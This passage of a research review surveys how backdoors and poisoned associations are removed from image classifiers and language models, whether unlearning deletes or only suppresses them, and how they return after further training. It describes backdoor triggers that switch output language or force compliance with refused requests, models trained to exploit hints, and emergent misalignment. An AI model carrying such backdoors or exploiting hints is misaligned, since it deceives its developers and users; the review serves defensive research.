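| Method | Healed | Accuracy lost on clean images |
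|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | None |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | None |
| Original dampening | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |

When Schoepf and colleagues gave the methods a single poisoned image, Potion healed 68.01%, while retraining healed 19.49%, hardly more than doing nothing. One image could represent the rest presumably because every poisoned image carried the same patch and led to the same label. The researchers also tested a patch that moved between corners and a wave pattern over the whole image. All of these triggers are fixed visual patterns, though, and a trigger defined by meaning might not depend on such a distinct group of parameters.

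Another approach is to find the missing examples. The *Δ-Influence* method starts from one test image on which the attack has worked, and needs no known poisoned example at all. It uses influence functions, which estimate how far each training example contributed to a given prediction. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means support for the prediction, the score is

∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

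where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on an example and H describes the curvature of the training loss. High scores alone turned out to be a poor guide to which images were poisoned. The researchers therefore pair the test image with a random label, blur, rotate or recolour it, and compute all the scores again. Poisoned examples lose influence nearly every time, since the altered image no longer shows the association they taught, while clean examples show no clear pattern. After many such alterations, the method flags the training images whose influence dropped sharply in almost every case. The developer then retrains without them.

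Li, Li and colleagues tested this method on three attacks and two datasets, with between 125 and 500 poisoned images among 50,000. It brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while the best alternatives did so in three. It also flagged many clean images. In the attack that spread a faint pattern over whole CIFAR-10 images, it found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it also discarded roughly 3,300 clean ones.

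Retraining lost little accuracy when clean images were removed by mistake. Continuing to train the existing model on the remaining images also worked well and took less compute. Dampening removed the poison's effect but reduced accuracy much more, because it also shrank parameters the model needed for clean images. Dampening is therefore the better choice when a developer is more likely to miss some of the poison, and retraining is better when false alarms are more likely.

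For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success from 100% to 0%. Removing the other 80.6% had no effect. The researchers conclude that a small minority of the poisoned images caused nearly all of the attack's success. This is plausible, but the comparison was uneven because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, given the reported precision of 3.3%, while the other set contained none. Removing clean images that resemble the target could also have changed how the model classified it.

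The method was less reliable when it started from a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image. On CIFAR-10, it found 8.4% of the Witches' Brew images this way, and the attack remained fully active. A developer who has seen a model act on an association may therefore do better to start from that case than from one of the training examples that produced the association. It is unclear whether the method would work on a language model's training data, because all these experiments used image classifiers and far smaller datasets.

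### Rare facts and popular facts

Deletion is easier to define for an association that a model learned from a few examples than for one it learned from thousands, though it may not be easier to achieve. A forget set can include every mention of an obscure discovery, whereas a model retrained without a few hundred pages about Paris would still learn from other pages that Paris is the capital of France.

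The results in *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk and colleagues) only partly support its conclusion that rare facts are easier to remove cleanly. With NPO, unlearning popular facts lowered scores much more than unlearning rare ones, both on the forget set and on the facts the model was supposed to keep. For rare and popular facts alike, the score fell about four times as much on the forget set as on the other facts. Gradient ascent removed rare facts more cleanly, with a ratio of about 2.8 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for popular ones. However, before unlearning, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on all the facts until it knew nearly every one. The original model had known few of the rare facts, so unlearning them mostly acted on recent fine-tuning.

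The same group separated these influences in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) with a benchmark called DUAL, or DUET in the full paper. It contains 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and measures each fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for the two things it connects. The questions range from one about the drug viltolarsen, near the bottom, to one about the capital of Poland, near the top. The researchers kept only facts that Llama-3.1-8B could already recall, then compared that model with a copy fine-tuned on those facts using a low-rank adapter.

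Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO were each used to try to remove either the rarest 5% or the most popular 5% of the facts about cities. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, as judged by another language model. Each range covers the three methods.

| Facts to forget | Model | Fall on those facts | Fall on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Pre-trained only | 22–24 | 9–17 |
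| Rare | Fine-tuned on the facts | 20–27 | 1–3 |
| Popular | Pre-trained only | 10–12 | 2–9 |
| Popular | Fine-tuned on the facts | 59–61 | 18–31 |

In the pre-trained model, rare facts were easier to forget, as expected. In the fine-tuned model, accuracy fell much further on popular facts, and unlearning them also removed more of the model's other knowledge. The cleanest result was for rare facts after fine-tuning, but unlearning may have undone little more than the fine-tuning itself. It left accuracy on those facts at 51% to 57%, close to the 58% that the pre-trained model had started with.

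Whether unlearning appears to work also depends on the measure. After unlearning, the pre-trained model's word overlap with the reference answers on popular facts rose from 0.766 to more than 0.9, but its judged accuracy on the same facts fell. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the higher overlap as a sign that unlearning acted as extra training. Given the drop in accuracy, unlearning may instead have changed how the model worded its answers.

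Results vary by model and method. In a fine-tuned Gemma-7B, gradient difference and NPO cut accuracy by 44 to 45 points on rare facts and only 2 on popular facts, the reverse of the Llama result. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own adjusted predictions, also made both versions of Llama forget rare facts more easily. In the fine-tuned version, the word-overlap score dropped from 0.987 to 0.648 for rare facts and from 0.935 to 0.865 for popular ones, with almost no loss elsewhere.

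In some runs, unlearning depended more on which parameters had been fine-tuned than on how popular the facts were. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters, NPO left the score for popular facts at 0.997, compared with 0.364 at the same learning rate when they fine-tuned an adapter. An experiment that plants an association with an adapter could therefore make unlearning look easier than it would be for an association learned by training the whole model.

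A fact's popularity may partly reflect how closely it is connected to other things the model knows. Shah (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that a model was somewhat more likely to still recall well-connected facts after one unlearning method, but somewhat less likely to after another, gradient ascent plus a penalty for drifting from the original model (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25). The second result is consistent with the heavy losses of popular facts under ascent in the fine-tuned Llama models, though the correlations are weak.

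None of these fact experiments included a retrained model, so they cannot show how much the models should have forgotten. *MUBox* compared unlearning with retraining on typical and odd photographs. The typical set was the 1,000 training images on which the original classifier had the lowest loss, and the odd set, tested separately, was the 1,000 with the highest. A model retrained without the typical images still classified 93.1% of them correctly, so there was little to forget. A model retrained without the odd images classified only 67.3% of those correctly. Several unlearning methods left accuracy on the odd images near 100%, up to 32.5 points above the retrained model. Others lowered it too far and damaged the classifier generally. Only SalUn came within ten points of the retrained model on the odd images while preserving the classifier's accuracy on new ones.

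## After unlearning, is the association gone or only suppressed?

Most unlearning methods seem to suppress an association and leave much of it in the model. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough for researchers to retrain from scratch without the forget set for comparison. Experiments on language models mostly suggest the same, but they usually lack this comparison, so it is harder to tell whether a model has recovered the old association or learned it again.

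### Forgotten pictures that came back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a classifier on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A model retrained without these pictures recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on the pictures to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked.

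The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which included none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

The retrained model's accuracy measures how many of these aeroplanes a classifier can recognise from training on other pictures alone. If fine-tuning had only repaired general damage from the unlearning, accuracy should have returned to that level. It rose higher, and the extra correct answers, half of the total, must have come from the original training on the forgotten pictures. The unlearning had therefore suppressed what the model learned from those pictures without removing it.

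Three of the methods, SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling, were especially vulnerable. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Circuit Breakers does something similar to the model's activations, and random relabelling trains the model on the forget set with random labels. The pattern also appeared with atypical pictures from all ten classes, with a larger network and on other image datasets.

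Typical pictures cannot show this effect because a retrained model still classifies nearly all of them correctly, as in *MUBox*. For odd examples, a low score after unlearning is therefore especially weak evidence that the model has lost them.

Clean training usually weakens a backdoor, but here it revived an association. One likely explanation is that the original parameters fitted the retain set and the forget set together, and unlearning moved them only a short way from that solution, so training on the retain set can lead back to it. Consistent with this, recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the model had never trained on.

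### Distance from the original model

To find out why some methods resisted better, the researchers measured how far each had moved the parameters. The distance is

d = √( Σ (θ_unlearned − θ_original)² )

where the sum runs over all the parameters. The methods whose forgotten pictures came back most easily had moved the model only a short distance, and those that resisted better had generally moved it further.

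Linear mode connectivity was their other predictor. They mixed the original and unlearned models in varying proportions,

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_unlearned

and tested the mixture at values of α between 0 and 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, a barrier separates them. A barrier separated the original model from the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random parameters. There was no such barrier between the original model and the one that SCRUB produced.

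Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance between the two models' parameters. One trains on the retain set and adds a term that rewards distance from the original parameters. Another adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every parameter, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set to repair it. Their network has about 11 million parameters, so the noise alone moves it roughly 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.

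Both methods resisted recovery much better than earlier ones, even when the later fine-tuning included some of the forgotten pictures. A third method, which trained the model to put a barrier between itself and the original, was less effective. It created a large barrier but moved the parameters relatively little, so the researchers consider the distance between the two models' parameters a more reliable predictor of resistance than the barrier. The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

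The noise method disturbs the whole model rather than targeting the forgotten pictures, then restores what the retain set can teach, so it resembles retraining but takes less compute. Noise without the repair would move the model just as far and leave it useless. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models, argues that distance alone cannot identify successful unlearning because random or destructive changes also produce a large distance. Its experiments suggest that which parameters move matters more than how far they move. A small distance is still a reason to suspect that the association was only suppressed.

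Small parameter changes may also explain why unlearned knowledge can return in language models after quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.5003 to 0.4998, rounding to two decimal places cancels the change because both values become 0.50. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their image classifiers. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable because these models have so many parameters that unlearning changes each one very little.

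### What stays inside the network

A model can stop giving an answer because it no longer computes the information behind the answer, or because its later layers no longer act on that information. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in an image model pretrained on a huge general collection of pictures and then fine-tuned on ten classes. They used each of 12 unlearning methods to try to remove one class, which was birds in one dataset and petrol pumps in another.

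The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond mainly to one class. When they switched off the 20 features most specific to birds in the original model, accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points and accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

In each unlearned model, they then altered the features of the forgotten class,

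new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for five of the methods and for retraining, with the change made at layer 10, the latest of the three layers they tested.

| Method | Birds, after unlearning | Birds, features restored | Petrol pumps, after unlearning | Petrol pumps, features restored |
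|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods left the class's features in the middle layers and changed only the decision the model based on them. The exceptions include EU-K, which resets whole layers. With SCRUB, restoring the features for petrol pumps at layer 8 or 9 raised accuracy to less than 1%, while restoring them at layer 10 raised it to 95.9%. Presumably, something between layers 9 and 10 was still blocking the class, and restoring the features at layer 10 bypassed it.

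The test has a weakness, though, because the restored values come from the original model and the factor of ten overshoots them. If a feature has the value 2 in the original and 1 in the unlearned model, its new value is 11. A high score therefore shows that the later layers still respond to the features of the class, but not that the unlearned model still produces them. For the same reason, a score of zero could mean that the features are gone or only that the later layers no longer respond to them.

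Retraining also complicates Jang and colleagues' conclusion. The retrained model started from the same general-purpose model and was fine-tuned without any examples of birds, yet restoration raised its accuracy on birds to 99.4%. They attribute this to knowledge of birds from the earlier training. If so, a method that scores 100% may have left no more influence from the fine-tuning data than retraining did. The experiment is better evidence that models keep general knowledge of a class than that they keep what they learned from a particular forget set.

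### Two features that share a direction

An unlearning method may suppress a feature because cutting it out would damage something else. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show how this can happen in a toy network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 16. With so little room, the features have to share directions, meaning that several of them affect the same combination of the four numbers. In the clearest case, features A and B push in exactly opposite directions along one line, so the network stores only the difference between them:

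stored value = x_B − x_A

Deleting that line to remove B also removes the information about A. In 30 networks of this kind, deleting it raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B instead, by training the network to keep B's output small, left the error for A unchanged.

In a simplified example of suppression, B's output is the stored value plus a constant called the bias, with any negative result replaced by zero. If the bias is −0.1 and B is present alone at strength 0.8, the output is 0.7. Suppression lowers the bias to −1.2, so the sum becomes −0.4 and the output is zero. The stored value is still 0.8, so returning the bias to −0.1 restores the output to 0.7.

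The real networks behaved similarly. Samanta and colleagues measured detection as the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Suppression reduced this from 0.853 to 0.504, and restoring the single bias raised it to 0.820.

Even the original network could not detect B perfectly, because different inputs can produce the same stored value. The value is −0.3 both when A is present alone at 0.3 and when A is present at 0.6 with B at 0.3. No change to the later computation can distinguish these cases, although B is present only in the second.

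A test of recovery needs inputs without the feature as well as inputs with it, because the output can increase even if the network has not recovered the feature. Suppose a researcher drops the minus sign from negative results instead of replacing them with zero. In the suppressed network with a bias of −1.2, B alone at 0.8 now gives 0.4, but A alone at 0.8 gives 2.0, so the output for B is larger when B is absent. In the experiments, this change reduced detection to 0.159, far worse than guessing.

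So far, Samanta and colleagues had kept the part of the network that compresses the inputs fixed. When they let it change and trained only the other 15 outputs, B's strength in the stored numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B had been disturbing the reconstruction of the other features. When they repeated this training with B absent from every input, its strength stayed at exactly 0.2. Clean data that never contains a trigger resembles the second case, which may be one reason it can leave a backdoor in place.

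The weakened feature was still partly present. A simple linear probe could no longer detect it, but a more flexible probe still scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little random noise to the activations reduced that score to chance.

The researchers imposed the shared direction in these networks. When networks learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% to 48% of runs, most often when the two rarely occurred together. The researchers do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

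### The same answers from different features

Suppression becomes a practical problem when someone trains the model further. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that if an unlearned model and a retrained one give identical outputs but represent the inputs differently, a single update to the final layer can make their outputs diverge.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the output be w · φ, where φ is the strength of the feature and w is its weight in the final layer. Suppose the feature is strong in the unlearned model (φ = 1) and weak in the retrained one (φ = 0.1), and the weight is zero in both, so neither model shows the behaviour. A training step changes the weight in proportion to φ, say by 0.5φ, and the new output is

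0.5φ · φ = 0.5φ²

This is 0.5 for the unlearned model, which kept the feature, and 0.005 for the retrained one, so the same update brings the behaviour back a hundred times as strongly in the unlearned model.

However, erasing features may not be enough to match a retrained model. Dolgova and colleagues built a dataset on which a model trained on all the examples relies on an easy shortcut. Deleting a group of examples, which can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, makes another pattern useful, and a model retrained on the rest relies on that pattern instead. The original model never learned this pattern, so a method that only removes features cannot reproduce the retrained model. In this setting, gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance of features, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

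They also tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier after deleting 20% of its training pictures. Some methods left the features close to those of the original model. Others changed the features a lot without bringing them closer to those of a retrained model, which is another reason not to treat distance from the original as proof of removal. They then froze each model's features and trained a new final layer to identify flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3%, and the unlearned ones scored between 75.5% and 89.7%. The highest-scoring unlearned model lacked about as many of the retrained model's features as the original did, so it may have done well simply because unlearning had changed little.

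### Language models

Without a retrained model for comparison, language model researchers usually test how easily the lost knowledge comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses much of what it should keep, and reversible if brief further training brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level.

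A single deletion was usually reversible and did limited damage. The 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B started with 78.9% accuracy on a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other data, lowered this to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One round of training on the forget set raised it back to about 77%.

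Xu and colleagues also performed up to 100 deletions in a row. With gradient ascent or random labels at moderate settings, accuracy collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set, but further training restored both. A model that performs badly after unlearning can therefore still retain most of what it learned. In other runs, the damage was permanent. In one case, the forgetting seemed to be both permanent and limited to the forget set, which is the ideal outcome.

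They explain the difference by where the parameters change. A small change near the output can spoil the answers while barely changing the activations in earlier layers, and it is easy to reverse. Changes spread across many layers are harder to undo. This fits the finding that image classifiers resisted recovery better when unlearning had moved their parameters further.

Training on the forget set restored accuracy fastest, but training on retained or unrelated data also restored it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested recovery on facts that the retraining data left out. After unlearning, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered none of the questions about the forget set correctly. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the others to more than 60% in the most extreme case. For most of the unlearning methods, harmless training data also brought back some of the forgotten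 knowledge. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that prompts can recover some forgotten knowledge without any change to the parameters.

Deeb and Roger had devised a stricter test in 2024. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn facts written as plain text, retrained it on 628 of them as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on another 157 that were independent of those 628. They counted only unlearning that reduced accuracy on other material by at most 5%, so a method could not pass by damaging the model in general. Retraining brought back hazardous technical information as well as historical dates.

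They also fine-tuned the model on the birthdays of invented people, then tried to delete those facts. Their results suggest that unlearning may appear more robust on recently fine-tuned information than on knowledge from pre-training, which is another reason for caution about experiments that plant an association just before deleting it.

### Earlier deletions undone by later ones

Developers may have to delete different things at different times, and a later deletion can partly reverse an earlier one. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can classify a picture by choosing the best description. The researchers deleted five classes of pictures one after another.

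For each deletion, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the class and recorded how the parameters changed. Applying the opposite change to the original model makes it worse at recognising that class. To delete several classes, they applied a simple average of the opposite changes. Accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0% after the first deletion and stayed there through the third, but rose to 4% after the fourth and 16% after the fifth.

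Lin and colleagues attribute the return to conflicts between deletions. If deleting one class requires a parameter to change by −0.4 and deleting another requires +0.3, the average is −0.05, and most of the first deletion's effect on that parameter is lost. Their method adds up the changes to each parameter, keeps only those with the same sign as the total, and averages them, so in this example it keeps −0.4. With this method, accuracy on the first class stayed at 0% through all five deletions.

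Conflict may be only part of the explanation. Simply averaging five changes also shrinks a change that only one deletion requires to a fifth of its size, whereas the new method leaves it at full strength. Because both methods start from the original parameters each time, they suppress the deleted class almost by design, and it returns whenever the opposing change becomes too weak.

Some of the largest apparent returns of knowledge in the study probably reflect a bias towards one answer. After five deletions with another method, LIP, accuracy on the first class was 74%, higher than before any unlearning, but accuracy on the classes the model should have kept was only 0.01%. The model was probably assigning most pictures to the first class whatever they showed. As in the toy network, the test must include pictures from other classes to distinguish recognition from this bias.

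### Recovery or fresh learning?

The quickest recoveries that Xu and colleagues report are the most open to the objection that the model simply relearned the lost knowledge, because the relearning data contained the forgotten material. They define reversibility by comparing the relearned model with the original, not with a model that never had the data. Without that control, we can't tell from a return from 66% to 77% how much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

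The objection is much weaker when the training data could not have taught the answers. Deeb and Roger generated the invented birthdays at random to make them independent, and they filtered a set of questions on hazardous subjects to remove overlap. Independence is harder to guarantee for real-world facts, but chance clues would hardly explain their recovery rate of at least 88% on facts from pre-training. Siddiqui and colleagues give the strongest answer, because they left every forgotten picture out of the fine-tuning data and fine-tuned a retrained model in the same way.

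*UNO* (2025) shows how much comparison with a retrained model can matter. In its experiments, image generators that had unlearned a class of pictures, and a control retrained without that class, each received 50 updates on 20 examples of it. Every unlearned generator then produced the forgotten class less often than the control did when the pictures were handwritten digits, but recovered more than the control when they were photographs of faces. Without the control, the digits that reappeared could have been mistaken for evidence of suppression, although a model that had never seen that class learned to produce it faster. The test was a single run, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

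## Which methods make the removal of a behaviour last?

In published experiments, the most thorough removal comes from retraining without the bad examples, or from rebuilding much of the model by training it on an unlearned model's answers. Training that takes less compute can make a known behaviour slow to return, but that doesn't prove the association has gone. Developers who don't know the trigger have weaker options, and most of the evidence for these options is about their immediate effect.

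### When the developer knows the behaviour

He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints, which raised its exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, and then compared several ways to remove the habit. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer, lowered the rate to 5.9%. Gradient ascent on the original bad examples lowered it only to 44.7%. Reinforcement learning on the 1,000 questions, with a reward for the right answer and a penalty for the hinted one, lowered it to 6.6%.

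The paper's own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), reached 2.0%. It addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. Once a model mostly ignores hints, nearly all the answers it produces in training are good, so it isn't trained to abandon a bad answer halfway through. Later training on bad examples could make it start such answers again.

To provide this practice, the researchers had the hint-following model answer each question 50 times and kept the answers that ended with the hinted option. PEARL cuts one of these answers off at a random point within the first 256 tokens and has the model continue from there. The fragment might end just after the model has mentioned the hint and written that it will follow it. The update uses only the continuation, so training doesn't teach the model to write the bad beginning. Training also includes ordinary questions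 with no fragment.

The model writes four continuations from each starting point. A right answer scores +1 and the hinted answer −1, and the training compares each score r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all four answers to an ordinary question are right, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If one of four continuations of a bad answer recovers (scoring 1) and the other three follow the hint (scoring −1), the mean score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The recovery then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training strongly reinforces the recovery.

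The table shows the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B after each treatment, and after further training on either the original bad examples or unrelated reasoning problems.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
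| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL's rate started lower, and training on the bad examples raised it by about 20 points, compared with 30 for the other two treatments. Unrelated training roughly doubled all three rates, so PEARL's advantage there comes mainly from its lower starting point. Some of that rise may not be a relapse, since Gupta and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also made untreated models follow hints more.

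Practice with half-finished bad answers does not fully explain PEARL's result. The model apparently also benefits from generating its own corrections. He et al. tried a supervised version that followed each fragment with a stock sentence of regret and then the correct reasoning. Its exploit rate was 8.4% immediately and 35.4% after 2,000 bad examples, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

PEARL did not reduce the model's accuracy on questions without hints, which was 58.7%, compared with 57.5% for the original model. The researchers also checked, on 30 hinted questions, whether the model's reasoning still led towards the hinted option when its final answer was correct. This happened in 33% of the hint-following model's correct answers, in at most 7% after any treatment, and almost never after PEARL.

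In the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL. Models trained with either method followed hints about 7.5% of the time after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model followed them much less often than the PEARL model. He and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does well when its examples directly address a narrow cue. However, this does not explain why PEARL lasted longer in GPT-OSS-20B, where the same kind of examples addressed the same cue.

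Ordinary reinforcement learning left Qwen3-4B's exploit rate at 74.8% and reduced its accuracy without hints to 25.1%, about half that of the original model. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented this failure, probably because the model then produced some good answers for the training to reward. Oddly, the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples also repaired the failed model, reducing its exploit rate to 5.2% and raising its accuracy to 50.8%.

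### Removal and resistance

For the hint-following habit, the published results on bad examples lack a control model that never had the habit, and the original planting run is a poor substitute. That run went through 2,000 examples three times in batches of 32, or about 190 updates. The later test used batches of 128, so the model had been updated only about 16 times after 2,000 examples. The original model might have ended up well below 70.3% after so little training.

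For broad misbehaviour, the researchers do seem to have run the control. Their model with emergent misalignment gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Because there was no trigger to target, they treated it with 500 general safety prompts, then trained it on insecure code again. Their results include a model labelled "Base", evidently the original GPT-OSS-20B, which starts at 1.45% misaligned answers.

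| Model | Misaligned answers immediately | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| Reinforcement learning, after brief fine-tuning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL, after brief fine-tuning | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

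The excess return over this control is −14 points for supervised fine-tuning on safe answers and −24 for PEARL, so both models were harder to corrupt than one that had never misbehaved. The treatments added resistance, but this does not prove that they removed the behaviour. Resistance may matter more than removal to a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model. A model retrained from scratch would not have the association, but it would also have no special protection against learning it.

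The comparison in the table probably exaggerates how much the half-finished answers contribute, because reinforcement learning worked better without the brief fine-tuning beforehand. The fairest comparison gave both methods 24 sampled answers per prompt and no preliminary fine-tuning. After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the model from ordinary reinforcement learning gave misaligned answers 1.50% of the time and the PEARL model 0.12%, or about twelve and one out of 800. Most of the durability seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, and PEARL adds to it.

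GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward in this experiment and judged the results, so PEARL could have learned to produce answers that this particular judge scores well. But three other judges rated no more than 1.38% of its answers as misaligned at any stage. On 48 further questions, 2.0% of its answers were misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 10.4% for supervised fine-tuning. A harder test would use prompts that resemble programming tasks, which brought out hidden misalignment in the models studied by Dubiński and colleagues.

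PEARL also needs many bad answers and a way to recognise them. He et al. took all their fragments from a single misbehaving model, so PEARL gives practice in recovering only from that model's kinds of failure.

### When the developer knows the trigger

If a developer can reproduce a backdoor at will, the aim is to make the model ignore the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) expresses this aim as

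p_new(answer | prompt with trigger) ≈ p_old(answer | prompt without trigger)

where p_old is the backdoored model and p_new the repaired one. The method edits the model's weights directly and requires the trigger, but not a clean copy of the model or the poisoned data. The definition concerns only what the model answers, so a repair of this kind needs a reactivation test as well.

A developer can sometimes find the trigger with an automatic search. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for models that fill in blanks across a text instead of adding one token at a time. The method then uses the trigger it finds to retrain the model on its own outputs for 512 ordinary prompts. Across twelve combinations of attack and model, the mean attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the usefulness of the answers hardly changed (3.57 before, 3.56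 after). The same search may not work on ordinary language models, and the immediate fall to 1% doesn't establish whether the removal would last through further training.

### Removing one backdoor to suppress another

A developer who can't find a backdoor's trigger might be able to disable the backdoor by training the model to ignore a different trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. They gave the models eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the tone positive or negative, put the text in capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

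To remove one of the eight backdoors, they trained the model for 20 updates on ordinary web text in which about 200 passages contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. They then tested the other seven. A control model given the same training without triggers kept its backdoors as strong as before, so any change in the other seven came from learning to ignore a trigger, not from the clean text.

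In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing language-switching backdoors affected the letter-case ones too. But removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected the two fixed sentences, which still appeared nearly every time. Removing the Bob backdoor, in turn, left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed sentences persisted in every model family, and Bouger and colleagues suspect that they depend on different or more robust mechanisms.

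Removal also transferred between stages of training. The French and German backdoors in Gaperon dated from its original pre-training, and removing either one removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both. This is encouraging for developers who worry about poisoned web pages, because planting and then removing a new association could help to remove one learned in pre-training.

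To explain which backdoors fall together, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and every other main component on prompts with a given trigger. If d_i(c) is the change in component c caused by removal i, the distance between two removals is

Σ |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|

summed over all components. A backdoor usually stayed active until another removal's pattern of changes came close to the pattern produced by removing that backdoor directly, and then stopped working abruptly. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.91. It was weaker in the Gaperon models, at about 0.7.

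The correlation combines measurements from successive points in the same training runs, so part of it may arise because both numbers fall as training proceeds. Developers also can't use the measure to detect that an unknown backdoor has survived, because computing it requires prompts with that backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping this will also disable any that an attacker has added. The main doubt is whether the models learned to ignore triggers in general or only odd three-word sequences. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. The same two behaviours had also shown little transfer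 when both triggers were words, so this test is weak evidence about whether the type of trigger matters. The experiments on decontaminating agents also suggest that similarity between triggers matters, because an old backdoor never survived if its trigger was the same type as the new one.

The removals did little damage, as scores on three standard tests stayed within about two points of the control's. But Bouger and colleagues did not run a reactivation test, so the transferred effect could be suppression rather than removal.

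### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a network, or sets their parameters to zero, in the hope that a backdoor occupies only a few of them. It requires no knowledge of the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested five ways of pruning backdoored language models, removing up to 90% of the targeted parameters or components. One backdoor made the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Removing whole components weakened this backdoor faster than it weakened the models' general ability.

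Removing individual parameters throughout the model reduced this backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but it also lowered the MMLU score to about 0.30. Guessing would score 0.25, so little of the model's knowledge was still usable. A second backdoor, which slanted the tone of the answers, persisted under pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model got worse. It was evidently spread through the network at least as widely as the model's ordinary abilities.

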